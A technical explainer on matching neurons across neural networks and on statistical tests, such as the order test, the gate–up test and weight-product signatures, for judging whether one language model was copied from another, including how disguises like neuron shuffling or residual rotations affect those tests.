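An assignment solver pairs every neuron of one model with a neuron of the other, even if the models are unrelated. Some of these pairs will look convincing. A pair may be a chance match, which looks similar only because the solver searched a huge number of pairings for high scores. Or it may reflect a shared feature, meaning that both neurons respond to the same thing, such as a comma, because both models learned from text full of commas.

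Neurons in two independently trained models can match by chance or because both models learned the same feature. Either kind of match can be mistaken for a sign of copying, so people might call both false matches. We can distinguish them by testing on new inputs, where a chance match disappears but a match from a shared feature stays as strong as before.

### Scores that come from choosing the best pairing

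Suppose the similarity scores between neurons are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. With two neurons in each model, there are two possible pairings, and a pairing chosen in advance has an average total score of zero. The better of the two pairings has an average total score of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, which is about 0.40 per matched pair, even though the matched neurons have nothing in common.

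Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, worked out how this effect grows. If $M_n$ is the highest total in an $n \times n$ table of independent standard normal scores, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M_n]}{n\sqrt{2\ln n}} \to 1 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty,$$

so in a large layer the average matched score is close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

The proof bounds the total from both sides. Each of the $n!$ pairings has a total with standard deviation $\sqrt n$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{n}\sqrt{2\ln n!}$, which is close to $n\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The lower bound comes from a crude method that goes through the rows in order and gives each neuron the best partner still free. With $m$ partners left, the best score is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, and $m$ is large for nearly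 every row, so the total is also close to $n\sqrt{2\ln n}$. This method therefore inflates the scores almost as much as an exact solver does.

*Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) notes that the maximum total score over all $n!$ pairings grows as fast as it would if the totals were independent, even though many pairings share some scores.

For random weights in a layer the size of Llama 2-7B's, the formula gives an average matched cosine of 0.067, the same as the earlier estimate of a neuron's largest wrong cosine. The formula is slightly too high at this size, and the two bounds put the average between roughly 0.057 and 0.064. Lifshits and Tadevosian's variance formula implies that the average for the row-by-row method differs by only about 0.00004 from one pair of random layers to the next.

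If trained weights were random, even an average of 0.07 would be strong evidence of a common origin. But with an effective dimension of 400 instead of 4,096, the chance average is about 0.19. The baseline depends so heavily on how the weights are distributed that a formula can't replace measurements on real independent models.

Activation matching has the same problem when probe data is scarce. With 100 independent inputs and 4,096 unrelated neurons per layer, the matched pairs would have an average correlation above 0.3. On another 100 inputs, the same pairs would average almost zero. An inspector can therefore choose the pairs on half of the probe data and score them on the other half. For weight matching, the inspector can choose the pairs by incoming weights and score them by outgoing weights.

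### Neurons that recur across training runs

In an early attempt to measure shared features, Li and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers modelled on the 2012 network AlexNet. All four had an ImageNet accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each filter in the first layer of one network, they found the most strongly correlated filter in another. The correlations of these pairs ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. One-to-one matches were strongest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and weakest in the fourth.

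Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core set of features, and that each also learned some rarer features the others lacked. Groups of neurons in different networks could also cover similar sets of features even when no neuron in one group matched a single neuron in the other.

These correlations come from so many image positions that sampling noise can't explain them. But natural images make many filters respond together, and the comparison had no baseline for filters without a shared feature, so a correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret.

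#### A baseline from rotated neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provided such a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five versions of GPT2-medium trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and recorded the activations of every MLP neuron on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

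They then replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons, which amounts to an approximate rotation, and searched again. The mixtures carry the same information as the original neurons, and the search has just as many candidates to choose from. If individual neurons had no special role, the mixtures would match equally well. Writing $\rho_{ij}$ for the ordinary correlations, $\bar\rho_{ij}$ for those with the mixtures, and $M$ for the set of other models, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

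$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}\right).$$

Because both terms are maxima over the same number of candidates, most of the selection effect cancels.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium exceeded it, an average of about 50 per layer of 4,096. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The comparison favoured finding matches because the models had the same architecture and training data, and a neuron's partner could come from any layer and be shared with other neurons. A one-to-one matching within each layer can't find stronger correlations than this search did.

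The universal neurons tended to have clear, narrow functions. Some responded to a single letter (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron), some to a comma in the previous position, and some to medical text. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, and they had unusually large weights. The pre-activations of most other neurons looked roughly normally distributed, as one would expect if those neurons mixed many features.

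A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them. For universal neurons, the highest correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 above that in the least similar model. An inspector could therefore use a few independent models to find which of the reference model's neurons tend to recur, and give those neurons little weight when comparing the reference model with a suspect model.

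Many universal neurons also had near-duplicates in their own model. GPT2-medium, for example, had 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. So even when two models share a feature, the pairing between their individual neurons can be close to arbitrary.

#### Recurrence during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues repeated the search in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), using five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training and 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold.

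| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most universal neurons had already appeared a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were also universal at a later one, and in the last two layers over 90% were. Nandan and colleagues found slightly larger shares of universal neurons than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture. That may be because they counted a neuron as universal for each pair of models separately, instead of first averaging its excess correlation over four models.

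Setting the outputs of the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. This is surprising because those neurons make up about 94% of the MLP neurons, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Both studies used small models, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the share of universal neurons may fall as models grow. At the sizes tested, if every neuron in one language model were matched to a neuron in an independently trained one, a few percent of the pairs would clearly share a feature, and most of the rest would be weak or accidental matches. In a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model, nearly every neuron should still respond much like the original neuron.

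These similarities also need not show up in the weights. Independently trained transformers represent a comma with different directions in the residual stream, so two neurons that respond to commas can have completely different incoming weights. This may partly explain why weight matching alone did so little to lower the loss barriers between large transformers.

### What the barriers show

Most of the evidence that independent networks can be matched comes from merging. Ainsworth and colleagues trained each pair of networks from different random starting weights, with the data in different orders. For MLPs trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three of their methods removed the barrier. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, a barrier remained at the usual width but shrank to zero as the layers became wider. Crisostomi later merged three ResNet20s at once, with zero barrier at 16 times the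 usual width. On ImageNet, matching two ResNet50s of ordinary width lowered the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better.

They also listed the cases where their methods failed:

- networks that are too narrow
- networks early in training
- VGG networks trained on MNIST
- MNIST MLPs trained with an unsuitable learning rate
- ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design leaves few neurons free to change places

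If a barrier remains after the search, either no permutation removes it or the search missed one that does. Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out that there are so many permutations that a failed search can't show which is true.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* shows that, for networks early in training, the search can fail to find a good permutation even when one exists. The researchers trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data. Weight matching failed on checkpoints from before about epoch 80. But when they applied the permutation from the end of training to the earlier checkpoints, the barrier in classification error was only 3 to 8 percentage points throughout, compared with about 70 for unmatched networks at the end of training.

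#### The role of large weights

The same study traced the failure to large weights, which mostly appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching did not change the result, but deleting the same number at random made it worse. Layers near the input became matchable sooner than deeper layers. Activation matching was generally more reliable for networks that were sparse or only partly trained.

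The random starting weights of two independently trained models don't correspond, so any similarity between the models has to come from the task, the data and the training procedure. Weight matching therefore depends mainly on the weights that training has made large.

This similarity appears in pruning as well as merging. The researchers pruned network A in many small steps and recorded which weights survived. They reordered this record to match network B's neurons, reset B's weights to an early stage of training, deleted those that had not survived in A, and retrained B. B reached its full accuracy with only about 7% of its weights left. When they used the record without reordering it, B fell short at every level of pruning.

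#### Matching through a third network

The researchers also tested whether each network has one ordering that suits all the others. They matched A and B separately to a third network, C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. It was much higher than after matching A and B directly, though it fell as the networks became wider. Independent networks therefore have no common order, although wider ones come closer to behaving as if they had one.

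### Two perfect networks that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which matching must fail. The inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The task is to classify a point as "yes" when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, and as "no" otherwise. The networks have two hidden layers with two ReLU neurons each, and an output of at least zero counts as "yes".

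In network A, the first layer computes $1 - x_1$, which is never negative, and $\max(-x_2, 0)$. The second layer turns the first value into $\max(x_1, 0)$ and passes the second on unchanged. Network B does the work in the opposite order. Its first layer computes $\max(x_1, 0)$ and $1 + x_2$, and its second layer turns $1 + x_2$ into $\max(-x_2, 0)$. Both networks then output

$$-\max(x_1, 0) - \max(-x_2, 0),$$

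which is zero exactly where the answer should be yes and negative everywhere else. They are perfect classifiers, and they compute the same function on the whole square.

There are only four ways to order B's neurons, so we can check every midpoint between the two networks.

| B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | Output of the averaged network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | $-1$ | 75% |
| Kept | Swapped | $-1$ | 75% |
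| Swapped | Kept | $-\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ | 75% |
| Swapped | Swapped | $-\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ | 75% |

Two of the averages output "no" for every input, which is correct on three quarters of the square. The other two output "yes" whenever $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$, which is wrong on a quarter of the square. A permutation can only reorder neurons within a layer, but these networks perform the same operations in different layers.

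Ainsworth and colleagues built these weights by hand, and they take the example as a sign that ordinary training favours solutions that can be matched. The example doesn't contradict the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, which covers only networks found by SGD. But an inspector can't conclude that two networks compute different things just because the barrier between them is high, even after the best possible matching. Someone could exploit this by moving operations between the layers of a copied model.

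### Why merging works when the weights stay far apart

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (ICLR 2025) found that independent networks merge well after matching mostly for reasons other than their weights being brought close together. Matching reduced the distance between two networks by 6.6% for VGG11 and 7.0% for ResNet20, both on CIFAR-10, and by 17.9% for MLPs trained on pictures of clothing and 20.3% for MLPs trained on MNIST. If the two networks' weights have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of zero before matching, these reductions correspond to cosine similarities of only 0.13 to 0.36 afterward.

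As a further check, the researchers estimated each barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around the two networks, a method that works if the networks are close together. For VGG11, the estimate was 2.96, but the actual barrier was 0.035. For ResNet20, the estimate was 7.52 and the actual barrier was 0.167.

Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

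$$W = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

Component $k$ measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_k$, multiplies this by the singular value $s_k$, and writes the result along the direction $u_k$. Reordering neurons changes the directions but not the singular values. Ten independently trained networks had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, so the layers differed mainly in their directions.

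In these terms, the total that weight matching maximizes for one layer is

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i^A s_j^B\,\big(u_i^A \cdot P_\ell u_j^B\big)\big(v_i^A \cdot P_{\ell-1} v_j^B\big).$$

Agreement between two components counts in proportion to the product of their singular values, so the matching mostly aligns the strongest components.

Suppose two matrices each have one component with a singular value of 10 and 100 components with a singular value of 2. The squared length of each matrix is $100 + 400 = 500$. If matching aligns the strong components perfectly and the weak ones not at all, the squared distance between them falls from 1,000 to 800, so the distance falls by 11%. But on an input along the strong component's direction, both matrices now give the same output, and so does their average.

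The researchers found that real inputs tend to lie along the strong directions in the hidden layers of sufficiently wide networks but not in narrow ones, which helps to explain why merging needs width. Even after matching, the two networks' strong directions were far from fully aligned. On a scale where 1 means that corresponding singular vectors agree fully, the strong components of VGG11 and ResNet20 reached only about 0.2, compared with almost 0 before matching. Activation matching produced much the same pattern.

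#### Low barriers without alignment

The study also compared weight matching with the Sinkhorn search that directly minimizes the merged model's loss. It matched pairs of networks, A and B, and then matched a third network, C, to A in the same way.

| | VGG11, weight matching | VGG11, loss search | ResNet20, weight matching | ResNet20, loss search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier between A and B | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
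| Distance before matching | 799.5 | 799.5 | 710.8 | 710.8 |
| Distance after matching | 746.5 | 799.8 | 661.1 | 711.1 |
| Barrier between B and C | 0.14 | 2.17 | 0.29 | 1.69 |

The loss search lowered the barrier between A and B almost as much as weight matching did, or more, but it brought the weights no closer and left the singular vectors almost completely unaligned. The search had apparently found permutations that happened to give a low loss at the midpoint between A and B, and these did not carry over to B and C. Weight matching left a much lower barrier between B and C, although it had not matched them directly, because aligning both with A also partly aligned them with each other.

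### Does a good merge imply copying?

In several settings, independently trained models routinely merge without a loss barrier once their neurons are matched. So if an inspector matches a suspect model to a reference model, averages the two and finds no barrier, that result alone doesn't show that one was copied from the other.

Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST classifiers that had started from different random weights. The merged network had a test loss of 0.073, while the originals had losses between 0.111 and 0.153, though its accuracy was slightly lower (98.3% compared with about 98.6%). They also trained two ResNet20s on halves of CIFAR-100 that had no images in common, with each class split 80/20 between the halves. After weight matching, the merged network again had a lower test loss than either original. A successful merge therefore doesn't show that one network was derived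 from another.

Suppose 95% of copies merge without a barrier after matching, and so do 90% of independent pairs with the same wide architecture. A barrier-free merge then raises the odds that one model is a copy of the other by a factor of only $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06. If only 1% of independent pairs merged that well, the factor would be 95. A barrier-free merge is therefore stronger evidence of copying for narrow networks and difficult tasks, where independent models merge less well. The strength of the evidence also depends on the matching method, because a search that directly minimizes the merged model's loss can lower the barrier between unrelated models, as it did for large transformers.

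It is equally unsafe to conclude from a bad merge that the suspect model wasn't copied. Weight matching can get stuck on a poor matching even when one model is an exact copy of the other, and a copier can rescale the neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which fine-tuned models did not always have a low barrier between them.

Distance separates independent networks from copies better than the barrier does. The next table compares the two groups. The values for the copies are calculated assuming the correct permutation and a cosine of zero before matching.

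| Pair of models | Reduction in distance after matching |
|---|---|
| Shuffled exact copy | 100% |
| Shuffled copy, fine-tuned to a cosine of 0.995 | 93% |
| Independent MLPs on MNIST | 20% |
| Independent VGG11s on CIFAR-10 | 7% |

After matching, the two MLPs in the third row had no barrier but were still four fifths as far apart as before.

Independent models resemble each other mainly in their large weights and strong components, because the task shapes these. A copy also inherits small weights and weak components that the task hardly determines. Removing the strongest components from both models before comparing them should therefore eliminate most of the resemblance between independent models but leave much of the resemblance between a copy and its original. Pruning, quantization and long retraining disturb weak components more easily than strong ones, so this comparison would suit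 lightly altered copies best.

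## Testing whether two models share an origin

Even independent models resemble each other after their neurons are matched, so a test of common origin has to establish how much resemblance arises without copying. The distribution of scores among independent models is called the null distribution. A p-value is the probability that a score drawn from this distribution would be at least as extreme as the observed one. If the p-values are correct, a threshold of 0.01 will wrongly flag 1% of independent models, or about ten out of 1,000, so screening that many models requires a much lower threshold.

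Zhu and colleagues developed two tests that use neuron matching. The order test compares the matching with the neurons' original order. Its p-values are provably correct, but the test fails if the neurons have been shuffled. The gate–up test compares two matchings with each other and still works after shuffling, though no one has proved its error rate.

### The order test

Fine-tuning leaves neurons in place, so a matching between a model and its undisguised descendant should pair neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. For each feed-forward layer, the inspector takes these steps:

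1. Compute the cosine similarity between each row of the reference model's up weights and each row of the suspect's.
2. Solve the assignment problem, which gives each neuron $i$ of the reference a partner $\pi(i)$.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the matching and the original order. For $h$ neurons it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

4. Convert $r$ into a p-value.

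The correlation is 1 if every neuron's partner has the same number, and it averages zero for a random matching. If a share $f$ of the neurons are matched to the partner with their own number and the rest are matched at random, it averages $f$. In a layer of 11,008 neurons, the correlation of a random matching has a standard deviation of 0.0095. If 5% of the neurons are matched correctly, the correlation therefore averages about five standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The test can therefore link two models even after training so long that most individual neurons would be hard to match.

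Fisher's method combines the p-values of the $L$ layers. The sum

$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom if the models are independent. Weak evidence adds up quickly. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined value would be about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

The inspector can match neurons by their hidden activations instead of their up-projection weights. Zhu and colleagues did this with sequences of random tokens, since the p-value is valid for any probe data.

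#### Why the p-value is exact

Every neuron in a layer starts with weights drawn from the same distribution, so every ordering of the neurons is equally likely. Ordinary training doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, so shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterward. The trained reference model and all its shuffled versions were therefore equally likely outcomes.

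Shuffling the reference model's neurons shuffles the matching in the same way, so if the suspect is independent, all $h!$ matchings are equally likely. This determines the distribution of $r$. Zhu and colleagues use the standard t-distribution approximation, which is close for layers this wide. The solver can maximize the matched cosines without affecting the p-value, because the test uses only which neurons the solver paired, not how similar they are.

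The proof requires no assumptions about the suspect model, so a developer who knows how their own model was trained can rely on the p-value without trusting whoever made the suspect. The proof would fail if the reference model's learning rates depended on how its neurons were numbered. Zhu and colleagues generalize it slightly to cover dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. They also prove that the layers' p-values are independent, as Fisher's method requires, because one can shuffle each layer separately.

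The same symmetry gives a p-value for any other measure of similarity. One shuffles the reference model 99 times, measures its similarity to the suspect model each time, and ranks the unshuffled similarity among the results. When Zhu and colleagues did this with the plain distance between the two models' weights, the test separated related from independent pairs, although earlier work had found raw distances unreliable. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01.

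#### Why shuffling defeats it

If someone copies a model and shuffles its neurons with a secret random permutation, the solver may recover that permutation perfectly. But the permutation has no correlation with the original order, so the p-value looks like that of an independent model. The test then misses the copy, though it still does not flag independent models as copies. When Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2-7B without changing its outputs and compared it with the original, the order test gave p-values of 0.52 using weights and 0.32 using activations.

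### The gate–up test

In a gated feed-forward layer, a copier who moves a neuron has to move both its gate and its up weights to keep the layer's output the same. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, reordering the gate weights changes the output unless the copier reorders the up weights in the same way.

The inspector runs both models on the same text and records each neuron's gate sum, before the nonlinear function, and its up sum for every token. The inspector then matches neurons between the models twice, once by gate sums and once by up sums, which gives two permutations. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the two permutations. A secret shuffle of the neurons changes both permutations in the same way, so it does not affect their agreement.

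In this example, a copier has moved a layer's five neurons to positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, and the gate matching recovers these positions. The table compares the gate matching with three possible up matchings. Five neurons have only 120 orderings, so we can count exactly how many agree with the gate matching at least as well as each up matching does.

| Up matching for neurons 1 to 5 | Sum of squared differences | Correlation with gate matching | Share of orderings that agree at least as well |
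|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | 22 | −0.1 | 0.61 |

In the first row the matchings agree completely, as they should for an exact copy. In the second, the up matching swaps the partners of two neurons. The third is typical of unrelated matchings. The order test would compare 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and give a correlation of −0.3 with a p-value of 0.74, so it would miss even the exact copy.

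Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the gate–up test either. The rotation of the inputs and the compensating change in the weights cancel, so every neuron's gate and up sums stay the same. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2-7B and two of its fine-tuned descendants by combining rotations with new normalization gains. The test value stayed below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for all three, which is about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision.

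Flipping the signs of every neuron's up and outgoing weights would probably still defeat the published version of the test. After the flip, the up sums of true partners have a cosine of −1, so the solver will avoid pairing them. Matching on absolute values should fix this.

### What the tests found

Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on 21 models with the Llama 2-7B architecture, which descend from six base models. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related and 141 independent. Both tests gave values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for every related pair. For the independent pairs, the order test's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. The gate–up values were nearly evenly spread, for single layers and for whole models.

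Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama derives from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of Amber and the original Llama, which were both trained independently of Llama 2.

A harder case is two models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two such 7-billion-parameter OLMo models and applied the tests at four points in training.

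| Training tokens | Order test (up weights) | Gate–up test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.027 |

Zhu and colleagues interpret these values as showing no false positives. A single value of 0.027 is unremarkable, since four independent tests would produce at least one that low about 10% of the time. But the gate–up value falls at every step, so the models may have been growing more alike in a way that the test detects. Four values are too few to tell, and the experiment stops at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on. Continuing the same two runs would be the obvious check.

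### The gate–up test's unproven error rate

The proof for the order test relies on shuffling the reference model's neurons. This doesn't work for the gate–up test, because shuffling changes both matchings together and leaves their agreement unchanged. A similar proof would need to shuffle the gate and up weights separately, but training adapts each neuron's gate weights to its up weights.

The gate matching and the up matching could agree even for independently trained models. Both sets of weights are applied to the same inputs, which tend to have a few very strong directions. If, in both models, the neurons whose gate weights point along a strong direction usually have up weights that do too, both matchings will tend to pair these neurons with one another. Shared features could have the same effect. If each model has a neuron whose gate and up sums both respond to commas, both matchings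 may pair those two neurons.

The 141 independent pairs limit how common this can be. If 1% of the neurons in each layer agreed for such reasons, the average correlation over 32 layers would be about 0.01, which is six standard deviations above zero, and the test values would be tiny instead of evenly spread. The share must therefore usually be much smaller than 1%. But agreement among about 0.3% of the neurons would be enough to explain the last OLMo value.

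The 141 pairs also provide less evidence than 141 independent pairs would. Six base models form only 15 pairs, and fine-tuned versions of the same two models will tend to give related results. Finding no false positives in 141 independent comparisons would limit the false positive rate to about 2% with 95% confidence, but with 15 comparisons the limit is 18%.

A gate–up value is therefore better treated as a score than a literal probability. A value of $10^{-300}$ is so far from anything seen in independent models that the missing proof hardly matters. A value of 0.001 is much harder to interpret, so the inspector should compare it with values for several independent models of the same design, preferably trained on similar data.

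### Tracing pruned and retrained layers

The gate–up test works on single layers, so an inspector can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Zhu and colleagues compared the 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B with the 28 of Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. They counted two layers as related if the test gave a value below 0.0001. If these values behaved like true p-values, fewer than one in ten searches of 896 comparisons would produce any false matches.

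All 28 layers of the smaller model had a counterpart in the larger one, in the right order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart, so Meta had apparently dropped every sixth layer in that stretch. The matching also showed which neurons survived in the first layer, where the smaller model's 8,192 neurons came from throughout the larger model's 14,336.

Llama 3.2-1B was harder to match, and the test found counterparts for only 13 of its 16 layers, missing layers 12, 13 and 14. Layers 7 to 11 came from layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the larger model. If that spacing continued, the missing three came from layers 24, 27 and 30.

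Zhu and colleagues also tried to simulate a copier determined to hide a model's origin. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2-7B, replaced one feed-forward layer with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained the new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers. For 31 of them, the test value between the retrained layer and Llama 2's original was below $10^{-170}$. Training had gone badly for the other one, layer 31, but its value was still about $10^{-26}$.

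A layer's input–output behaviour appears to largely determine its individual neurons, so a new layer that closely imitates the old one recovers them, even though it inherits no weights. This makes the test hard to evade, but it also means that a low value for a single layer can come from close imitation as well as from copied weights.

The same kind of imitation extends the test to models without gated layers. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-2 with other models by training a gated layer to imitate each model's first feed-forward layer, then running the test on the gated layers. The p-value was $3 \times 10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned descendant, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT, which was trained independently.

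### Fitted rotations and the matrix-based homology test

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo a rotation by estimating it with least squares, to compare the weights directly. This aligned independent models too, whether they fitted the rotation to weights or activations, so they concluded that the approach was unreliable.

Zhang and Goldstein also fit a rotation $\tilde U$ to the two models' embeddings, but they measure how close $\tilde U$ is to a permutation rather than how well it fits. If one model is a copy of the other, with or without its channels reordered, $\tilde U$ should be close to a permutation. They argue that for independent models, $\tilde U$ should resemble a rotation drawn uniformly at random.

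An assignment solver finds the permutation $P$ that maximizes the trace of $P\tilde U^\top$, which is the sum of the entries of $\tilde U$ at the matched positions. Call this maximum $c$. For a random rotation and a fixed permutation, the probability of reaching $c$ is roughly $e^{-c^2/2}$ or less. Since the solver searched all $n!$ permutations of $n$ channels, Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

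$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

For the 4,096 channels of Llama 2-7B, the bound falls below 1 once $c$ exceeds about 245, which is an average matched entry of 0.06. An exact copy has $c = 4{,}096$. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 channels, so $c$ has to exceed 102 for the bound to fall below 1. In the experiment that gave this model a new tokenizer and retrained its embeddings, $c$ was 94.5 after 1.64 billion tokens, which is not significant. After 3.28 billion tokens, it was 179.6, for a p-value of about $10^{-4750}$.

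On LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated language models, the method classified every pair correctly, and any threshold between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-125{,}105}$ would have given the same results. The p-values assume that the fitted rotation is uniformly random. This would be true if training treated all directions in the residual stream alike, but Adam adjusts each weight separately and so favours the individual channels. If both models developed a few unusually large channels, the fit might align those with each other. Zhang and Goldstein found no such effect when they trained small models on the same data from different random seeds; the embeddings showed no significant relationship.

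#### Shared starting weights

Models that started from the same seed but were trained on different data did show a clear relationship. Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related, and Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence also requires separately drawn starting weights. A positive result could therefore mean that two developers ran the same code with the same default seed. It also can't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

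Methods differ in how far into training they can detect that two models started from the same weights. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) measured a distance between models that runs from 0 to about 1.57 for completely unrelated ones. The two versions of Pythia-410M, trained with and without duplicate texts, had a distance of 0 before training, so they must have started from identical weights. By the end of training the distance was 1.55, which made them almost unrelated by this measure, even though they were never independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

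### Comparing products instead of neurons

An inspector who only wants to know whether two models are related may not need to match neurons at all. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the outgoing and incoming weight matrices of each feed-forward layer:

$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = \sum_j o_j u_j^\top,$$

where $u_j$ and $o_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $j$. The order of the neurons disappears in the sum. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes nothing either.

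Independent models can still have similar products, because training makes $M$ resemble a multiple of the identity matrix in every network with a residual stream. Thakur and Khoury remove this shared part:

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where $d$ is the number of residual channels. What remains is the centred residual signature. The cosine similarity between two layers' signatures measures how related they are, and an assignment solver pairs the layers of the two models, which takes almost no time for a few dozen layers. The average over the matched layers is the final score. In small GPT-2-style models, centring lowered the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

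The comparison took 5 milliseconds on these models, which had six layers and about 30 million parameters. Weight matching with a correction for rescaling took 388 milliseconds. Both methods separated descendants from independent models perfectly, even after shuffling. For a layer the size of Llama 2-7B's, the product takes about $1.8 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, while an exact assignment takes up to $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ steps that are harder to parallelize.

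With Llama 2-7B as the reference, the chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99 and CodeLlama scored 0.34. Seven independent models with similar architectures scored at most 0.0004. Thakur and Khoury call a suspect related if it scores higher than every independent model tested. With $n$ independent models, the p-value is at most $1/(n+1)$, so seven models guarantee only a p-value of at most 0.125. The gap between 0.34 and 0.0004 is convincing, but as with the gate–up test, the formal error rate doesn't reflect the strength of the evidence.

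Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the residual stream would destroy the signature's similarity. They argue that learned normalization gains prevent such rotations in widely used models, but Zhu and colleagues' disguise rotates the stream and replaces the gains while provably preserving the outputs. The disguise defeated HuRef, an earlier method that compares products of weight matrices. HuRef's three scores for Llama 2-7B and a disguised copy were between 0.08 and 0.10, similar to some of its scores for independent models.

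Reordering the residual channels also moves the entries of $M$ and should be enough to prevent the signature from detecting a copy. It requires no special handling of the gains. The inspector can undo the reordering by first using the embeddings to match the channels. Ritch avoids the problem by moving the normalization gains into the neighbouring weights, then multiplying the products by the embedding and output matrices. The result describes how each layer relates tokens to tokens, and rotating the residual stream does not change it. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters this way would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting downloads.

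### False positives from comparing activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations without matching neurons. Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs, and let $Y$ hold the other's. The tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ record how similar each model's responses are to every pair of inputs. After centring both tables, which gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, CKA is their cosine similarity:

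$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L\rangle_F}{\lVert \bar K\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar L\rVert_F}.$$

Rotating the channels replaces $X$ with $XQ$, and $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the full proof that reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the channels leaves CKA unchanged. This invariance makes CKA attractive for testing disguised models, but it can give false positives for two reasons.

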